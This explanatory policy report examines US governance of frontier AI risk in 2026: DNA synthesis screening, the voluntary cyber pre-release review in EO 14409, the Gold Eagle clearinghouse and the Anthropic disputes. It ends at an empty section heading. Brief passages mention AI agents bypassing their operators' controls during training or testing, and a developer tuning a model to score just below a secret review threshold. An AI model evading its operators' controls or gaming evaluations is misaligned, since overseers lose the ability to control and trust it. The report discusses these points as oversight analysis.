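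Suppose that a university laboratory with a federal grant then orders 300 nucleotides of viral DNA. A nucleotide is a single letter of the genetic code, and the policy covers orders of 50 or more. The order would go through these steps:

1. The laboratory chooses a supplier from a public list kept by HHS in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and sends the sequence to a screener, a company or software service that NIST has tested and verified.
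3. The screener checks the sequence against a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains.
4. If the screener flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern that it cannot resolve.
5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describes the main change as a move from suppliers' own assurances to verification by NIST. A laboratory that buys from an unverified supplier can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. A benchtop synthesis machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks.

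The policy gives each body a task that suits it. NIST writes and runs tests, HHS and the Department of Agriculture know the institutions that handle pathogens, the FBI can investigate a customer, and funding agencies can withhold money. But NIST gets the most new work, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do everything it must in a short time. He still considers the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress.

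Specialists quoted in the same article see several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use, and that scientists can modify an existing organism without ordering a long piece of DNA. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new methods of assembling genomes from short fragments have already made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. Their admission is somewhat more credible because they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security and strongly supports screening.

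The largest gap is that the policy does not legally bind privately funded laboratories or suppliers that serve only private customers, because it rests on conditions attached to federal money. A supplier that skips the checks can undercut one that pays for them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress for a universal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI lists two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and urges Congress to combine them in 2027.

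American law does not reach foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could still lead many of them to adopt screening. That is plausible for large exporters, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

### Where the developer's duty ends

A DNA supplier must report suspicious orders to stay on the approved list, but no federal directive seems to require AI developers to report suspicious conversations. In October 2026 Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity policy in Biden's White House, discussed five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic had disclosed, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). A company can ban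 an account itself, but finding out whether the owner has a laboratory is the FBI's job.

Threat information also has to move from the government to developers, and the government decides what to share. NNSA chose which indicators Anthropic could see. In biology, a developer can learn much from journals and scientists it hires, but it cannot know which groups intelligence agencies are watching or which pathogens those groups have tried to obtain.

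Test design follows the same division. NNSA has to write the most sensitive nuclear questions. In biology, developers design many of their own tests and may invite outsiders to review the results. SecureBio, for example, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report and called the exercise the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire. CAISI and the UK institute have also had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A developer that designs its own test can unintentionally choose an easy one, which is a good reason for an agency to set at least part of it.

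Developers are responsible for safeguards even when an agency supplies the knowledge behind them. NNSA checked the nuclear classifier's labels, but Anthropic built the classifier, chose how much traffic it would cover and decides what happens to a flagged user. The developer also decides whether to release a model, whatever an agency advises.

Panjabi thinks the government and the companies should agree in advance on what would count as an emergency. In 2023 the White House Situation Room alerted him that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already settled on sustained human-to-human transmission as the sign of a possible pandemic. They found no evidence of it, so he advised against alerting the president. For AI he proposes similar triggers, each with a matching response. If there is evidence that a person without advanced training used a model to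 solve experimental problems that used to require an expert, the response would be independent testing before release. If an AI-generated dangerous sequence turns up in an order to a DNA supplier, the response would be tools to trace sequences to the systems that designed them.

His proposal addresses a weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which mentions biosecurity but largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. But both triggers would be hard to observe in time. A novice who succeeds with a model's help may do so in private, and a supplier may be unable to tell that AI designed a sequence. Testing before release should therefore not wait for the first trigger.

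### One lead agency or several

In his letter, Ossoff asked OSTP which agencies were best equipped to oversee synthetic DNA and whether Congress should create a new one for AI and emerging technologies. The case for a single lead agency draws on the nuclear example. NNSA could work with one company to agree on a test, share a list and check a classifier because it had both the expertise and the authority to decide what to share. In biology, a developer may get different advice from HHS and CAISI. When OSTP missed its deadline on DNA screening by fifteen months, no other agency could issue the policy.

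It is not obvious which agency should lead. HHS has the most biologists but little experience of testing frontier models, and it funds much of the research that a strict regulator might limit. CAISI has the agreements with developers but a small staff. The Energy Department's laboratories have biologists, powerful computers and secure buildings, but they do not run public health programmes or investigate crimes. A new agency would need a statute and several years to recruit staff, and would take scarce specialists from the offices that now employ them.

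Biological risk is also hard to assign to a single agency. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), deals separately with general-purpose models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. A rule on data affects researchers who may never use a frontier model, and a rule on DNA orders affects companies that do not train one. Dividing the work among agencies also gives some protection against one bad decision. When the White House cut its biosecurity team, NIST still had its own programme on synthetic DNA. The protection is limited, though, because the administration also weakened biological units in two other agencies.

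A small coordinating team with authority looks more practical than a new agency. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls for restoring this kind of capacity in the White House and updating the national strategies. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would also order a government-wide assessment of biosecurity powers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. One agency could still lead the narrower job of testing models. Developers already give CAISI their models, so it is the natural candidate, provided that HHS and the national laboratories are required to lend it biologists and someone is required to pay for them.

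### No biological counterpart to the cyber review

No directive the White House published in 2026 seems to create a biological version of the cyber review in EO 14409. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order's benchmark and threshold measure cyber capabilities. The public text of NSPM-11 does not add a biological review.

Of the administration's two published policies on biology, NSTM-6 covers the sale of DNA, and the policy on high-risk life sciences research, published on 28 July 2026, bans certain dangerous experiments, including work that makes pathogens more harmful. Neither regulates AI models. According to Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the research policy excludes purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Under the policy, OSTP must convene an interagency group on developments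 in biology and AI. The group could notice that models are becoming more dangerous, but its stated task is to monitor, and no developer has to give it a model.

In August 2026 Politico reported that the White House was starting a programme involving its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official, according to The Jerusalem Post. The programme would bring together officials who had just worked on a review of frontier models and a department with expertise in pathogens. By December the administration does not seem to have published an order or a biological benchmark for the programme, or publicly named a lead.

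## The June 2026 executive order: cyber testing before release

The cyber review in EO 14409 traces back to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but limited its release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it.

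Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had a similar tool. Attackers could use the same model to find flaws to exploit, so it matters who has it first. However, Anthropic warned that rivals could have comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

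The White House had mostly left AI developers alone but changed course after Mythos Preview alarmed officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. One early draft would reportedly have made government review of new models mandatory, and the draft that reached Trump in May gave the government 90 days to review each model. He withdrew it on 21 May, according to CBS News, as cited in Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026). The length of the review was one of his objections.

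Twelve days later, Trump signed an order with a 30-day review. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the shorter period a compromise between the administration's national security officials and its opponents of regulation. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the signed order with the leaked May draft and found few other differences. If he is right, the May draft was already voluntary, and the final argument was more about delay than about whether the government should see the models. On the day Trump signed, Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

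### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified test of cyber capability and design a voluntary framework for using it. The Federal Register text divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmark and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; Commerce, through NIST |
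| Determine that a model is covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; Director of CISA; other Defense officials as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments, with developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

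The NSA, CISA and the Treasury lead the work on the benchmark. They only have to consult NIST, through the Secretary of Commerce, although several press accounts describe it as one of the benchmark's builders. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on the list of officials to consult when the NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered. NIST, which holds the government's testing agreements with developers, therefore has no guaranteed say in that decision.

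The order is unclear about who sets the threshold and who applies it to each model. It directs the three departments to determine the threshold, but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both.

The framework has to let developers do three things. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The sequence closely follows Project Glasswing, with a government review added at the start.

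Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results, which makes these conditions important. Under its last paragraph, section 3 cannot be read to authorize any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

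### Counting the 30 days

The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it. Many press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), for example, says companies offer access for up to 30 days "before release".

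Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027. The government can get access at most 30 days earlier, on 30 January. If the developer then plans a public release on 1 May, officials could first see the model up to 91 days before the public does, about as long as the review in the draft that Trump rejected. The order does not settle whether their access continues after 1 March.

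The partner stage can last months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April and was still adding partners in June instead of releasing it to the public. Government testers could use that time to look for flaws before the public gets access. If a developer releases its model to partners and the public on the same day, the government gets only the 30 days. If the developer skips the partner stage, the order does not make clear which date the 30 days should precede.

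The developer also has to find out whether its model is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that decision. If the NSA needed two weeks to run the benchmark and decide, the developer in the example would have to approach the agency by 16 January to allow the full 30 days. Developers often improve a model until shortly before release, so the version the NSA measures in January may be weaker than the one partners receive in March.

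### Cyber defence under section 2

Section 2 deals with repairing software. If several developers will soon have models like Mythos, reviewing one release only delays the threat, and somebody has to make repairs in the meantime. Most of the section's tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July 2026.

The order required the Secretary of War to prioritise defending the Pentagon's networks. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for protecting classified and military systems, had to do the same for those systems. Outsiders can see little of either effort. CISA had to issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory cybersecurity instructions, to civilian agencies. The directive it issued after the order encourages agencies to first fix flaws that attackers can exploit and that pose a demonstrable risk, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven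 Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). CISA cannot give private companies such orders, though they may follow the same approach.

CISA also had to make cyber tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools could include covered frontier models. This connects the two halves of the order, since developers choosing their own partners would be unlikely to choose a small water company. Early access to a powerful scanner would do little for a company with nobody to run it, so CISA would have to supply services as well as software.

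The order funded almost none of this work. It gave OMB 30 days to check whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, but it added no money to those programmes. OMB's findings do not seem to be public. The order also told the Office of Personnel Management to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

### The clearinghouse

The largest new body under section 2 is the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. It must prevent organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution.

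The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The launch came twelve days after the deadline, but officials said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, so the Treasury may have formed it on time. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on banks and other financial institutions, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

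When the administration launched Gold Eagle, it did not say who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. CISA answered part of the last question in August, when it and the Treasury released Gold Eagle's software. The software does the initial sorting of reports, and VINCE, a platform CISA already used, handles the cases that follow, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

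Suppose an electricity company uses a frontier model to scan an open-source program that many utilities run, and the model finds a flaw that would let an intruder take control without a password. The flaw would travel roughly like this:

1. The company sends a report to Gold Eagle. The software checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. Duplicates are likely, because companies that scan the same program with the same model will often find the same flaws.
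2. If the report meets CISA's conditions for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, where CISA can work with the company and the people who maintain the program.
3. The maintainers write and test a patch. CISA can help them and press them to hurry, but Gold Eagle gives it no power to order a repair.
4. CISA, the maintainers and the company disclose the flaw at the same time. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets this as its goal, so that users receive clear advice when they learn of the danger.
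5. Civilian federal agencies install the patch in the order of priority that CISA's directive calls for. The electricity company and other private users decide for themselves when to install it.

CISA could do most of this before June 2026. Congress had already authorised it to receive reports of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Gold Eagle mainly adds capacity at the first step, where AI scanning has increased the number of reports. CISA was also replacing VINCE, the platform used for the later steps. SEI/CERT's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* (2026), a notice from the Carnegie Mellon University team that ran VINCE, gives 17 September as the replacement's launch date and tells users to send all CISA reports there after 17 November.

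### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Cybersecurity specialists doubt that better sorting will be enough. Experts cited in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first, but considered the government's promises overblown. Luta Security, which specialises in vulnerability disclosure, compared a disclosure programme that lacks the means to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

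Part of the difficulty is the number of flaws. If scanners find 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers can repair 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month, however well officials sort it. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, and neither the Treasury nor CISA can make them work faster. Sorting still helps because it can direct the 200 repairs to the worst flaws. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, made a similar point at a security conference in August when he called for "ruthless prioritization".

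The clearinghouse also depends on companies' willingness to report, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* identifies trust as the condition for its success. A company that reports a flaw in its own systems gives officials, and perhaps later a court, evidence of weak security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing certain threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the Act covered Gold Eagle and to look for other protection, such as in the contract terms for taking part.

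The NSA's involvement may make some companies more cautious, because they could fear that officials would keep a useful flaw for attacks on foreign networks instead of getting it fixed. Clear public rules against this would help, but the administration does not seem to have published any for Gold Eagle.

The White House said that it had built the system with the government's "existing authorities and resources", so staff and computing power have to come from other work. The Treasury's 2027 budget is consistent with this, as it contains no specific request for the system. There seem to be no published figures on what Gold Eagle costs, how many flaws it has handled or how quickly anyone repaired them.

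### A finished framework that nobody published

A White House official said on Monday 3 August that the section 3 framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained, who its readers were or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) confirmed that a meeting with industry was planned for the next day.

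The order called for a framework designed with developers. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details as the meeting approached, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) describes the companies as reviewing a current draft, so officials may still have been open to changes. If they were not, developers had only a small part in the design.

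The meetings on 4 August took place at staff level. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. Officials also told the firms about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

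The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. No public version seems to have appeared by December. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, but no full reply seems to be public.

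Little is known about the framework's contents beyond what the order requires. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations agencies were already running. It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, or whether a developer in the scheme can still show an unreleased model to a foreign government. The second question is pressing for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release. The British government did not answer Axios's questions on the subject.

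### Which models the government has seen

The government has not published a list of models that developers submitted under the framework, and no official seems to have named a covered frontier model. The NSA's deputy director said in August that his agency wanted access to every model, but he did not confirm that it had received access to any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government has used the benchmark to designate a model, or whether any developer has refused a government request.

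The best-documented case came before the framework existed. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before launching them on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching them openly as it had intended. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post and promised to work with officials on wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reproduces these statements.

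Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government of their participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities vetted by the federal government, which suggests that officials could reject a partner. Either way, the government was already using the order's sequence of review, release to partners and wider release five weeks before the deadline for designing it. The public record does not show what test officials applied to GPT-5.6, what they found, or why they were satisfied by 8 July.

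### Who checks the NSA

The NSA's secret knowledge of attacks qualifies it to build the benchmark, but the secrecy means nobody outside the agency can point out a badly designed test. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to one agency's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. A threshold that is too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and one that is too low would make ordinary models wait for review.

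Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on developers for money. The centres would assess the evaluations, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

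This would catch technical mistakes, but the proposal has the assessors chosen by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that relies on the Pentagon for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that it has chosen the wrong threshold. A laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department would be more independent. Any assessor would take up part of the only 30 days available.

The NSA has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. The tasks could also reveal to foreign governments which attack methods the agency knows about. The exact threshold may be worth hiding too, because a developer that wanted to avoid review could adjust its model to score just below it.

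These reasons apply to only part of the framework. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified and does not forbid publishing the rest. An attacker would learn very little from a developer's timetable, the duties of officials who handle its model or the grounds for choosing a partner. Agencies can also explain their expectations publicly. In October, for example, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

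As the commentator on LessWrong pointed out, secrecy can also keep the findings from a developer's own engineers, most of whom lack clearances. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to share.

### Who gets a head start

The order contains no criteria for trusted partners beyond its general aims. This matters because a company that receives a powerful model two months early can repair its own software while its competitors wait, and may also build products on the model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Smaller developers complain that they may have to decide whether to submit a model without having seen the terms their larger rivals discussed with officials.

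Mondaq and the Federation of American Scientists criticise the lack of criteria. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish standards based on what an organisation does. For example, an electricity grid operator might qualify because many people depend on it, and the maintainers of a widely used program might qualify because a flaw in their work could affect everyone who uses it. Publishing these standards would not reveal any test, and a rejected company could at least see what it lacked.

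Without them, officials can reward friends and punish opponents. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in June that such powers could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. In August, Londoño (2026) also criticised the decision to keep the framework secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration granting early access to the Republican National Committee before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public currently would have no reliable way to find out.

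The developer has some protection because it chooses partners jointly with the government. It can propose a hospital or a bank and argue for it. How much this protects the developer depends on what the government can do if the two sides disagree, which the order does not specify.

### How voluntary the review is

Developers can lawfully ignore the framework. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models, though Kimi K3's weak results in CAISI's July tests suggest that their absence was not yet the most dangerous gap.

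Industry groups mostly prefer the voluntary approach. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order as a phased way to evaluate models that prioritizes protecting critical infrastructure. The short review also reduces the concern about delay. A developer can continue its own tests and launch preparations during the 30 days, so the review need not postpone a release if the developer plans for it.

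On the day the order was signed, OpenAI went further than its provisions by calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to both real safety concerns and business interests, since large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, doubts that the government can oversee frontier models alone and has suggested a body that developers would fund and a regulator would back.

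Other critics think the review is already compulsory in practice. They point to the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks later. On the day of that launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress agreed in August and accused the administration of contradicting its own bar on licensing.

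The accusation describes the pressure fairly, but it is a less fair reading of the order's text. The bar covers only what section 3 authorises, and the order does not limit powers that officials hold under other statutes. The Commerce Department acted under one of those, export control law. Those powers, rather than the framework, gave OpenAI a reason to worry about refusing.

A formal licence would be much harder to defend in court after the steel seizure case. The order invokes no statute that could support one, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block an attempt. But courts can only rule on a dispute, and a developer that delays a launch because an official asked has no order to challenge. It may also have commercial reasons not to sue a government that can restrict its exports and buy its products. The government can therefore achieve more with an informal request than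 with a rule it would have to defend.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Under such a law, officials would have to give reasons for delaying GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could contest them. But the law would also give the government the power to stop releases, a power EO 14409 expressly disclaims.

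### A test for one danger

The threshold measures only cyber capabilities, but it may also cover some models that are dangerous in other ways, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at many tasks. For example, a model that can write working attacks on web browsers may well know a lot about biology too.

The review would not necessarily include a biological test. The NSA and CISA, which lead the technical work, are cyber agencies. The framework also has to set conditions on how the government uses a developer's model, and a developer could insist that officials use it only to assess hacking. To test whether the same model could help with pathogens or nuclear weapons, NIST or the Energy Department would need a separate agreement. They would also have to finish before the release date, which the cyber review would not have delayed.

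## Compulsion under existing law: the Anthropic disputes and the FTC inquiry

EO 14409 lets developers decide whether to show their models to the government, but officials keep the powers Congress gave them for other purposes. These include powers under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect reports. In 2026 the Defense Department used procurement law and the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating several developers.

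### The contract dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded a term allowing "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

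The department did not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. Anthropic also builds restrictions into the model, so a commander might discover one only when the software refused a task. Anthropic's limits mattered only where the law would have allowed such surveillance or weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about those lawful uses.

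President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

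The designation reaches other companies through a standard clause that forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Ending the contract would have stopped only the department's own purchases. Suppose a firm makes radar parts for the Pentagon. Its engineers cannot use Claude to design them, but it is less clear whether its accountants can use Claude for payroll, or whether the firm must give up an office program that includes Claude. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid such questions.

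### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin ruled that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description. She also found that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

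On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The company's good intentions did not change the result, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the majority opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

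The different wording of the statutes explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw its actions as punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute over a contract term and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review says that a software company might count as a risk on the majority's reading if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends out updates. The secretary must still find that no milder measure would work, but the court accepted his preference for a "clean break"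 over a review of each system, so this requirement may not restrain officials much.

The ban on contractors remains in force. The California court granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but the injunction does not affect the designation under the 2018 Act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. No decision on that challenge seems to have been published by December.

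Trump had also told all federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, but some were working with the company on AI security by the spring. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and unnamed national security agencies from April to June, while officials developed EO 14409. The NSA was also involved, even though it is part of the Defense Department. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers were among those who raised concerns in June about Anthropic's newest public model.

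### The suspension of Fable 5

That model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave selected partners access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

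Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere, including one of the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown on the day of the letter. Anthropic explained on 30 June that it had switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as requiring Anthropic to suspend access, which is accurate in effect but broader than the letter's terms.

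| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, with public access from 1 July | Controls lifted, with access still widening in coordination with the government |

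The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick acted through the Bureau of Industry and Security, using an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau require a single company to get a licence for a particular item, immediately and without public comment. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology, and a regulation on military intelligence users. Officials feared that such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power under the Act before.

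Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision or was required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but the bureau does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick could therefore act within days, but an agency that had tested the model was not guaranteed a chance to object.

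### The evidence for the suspension

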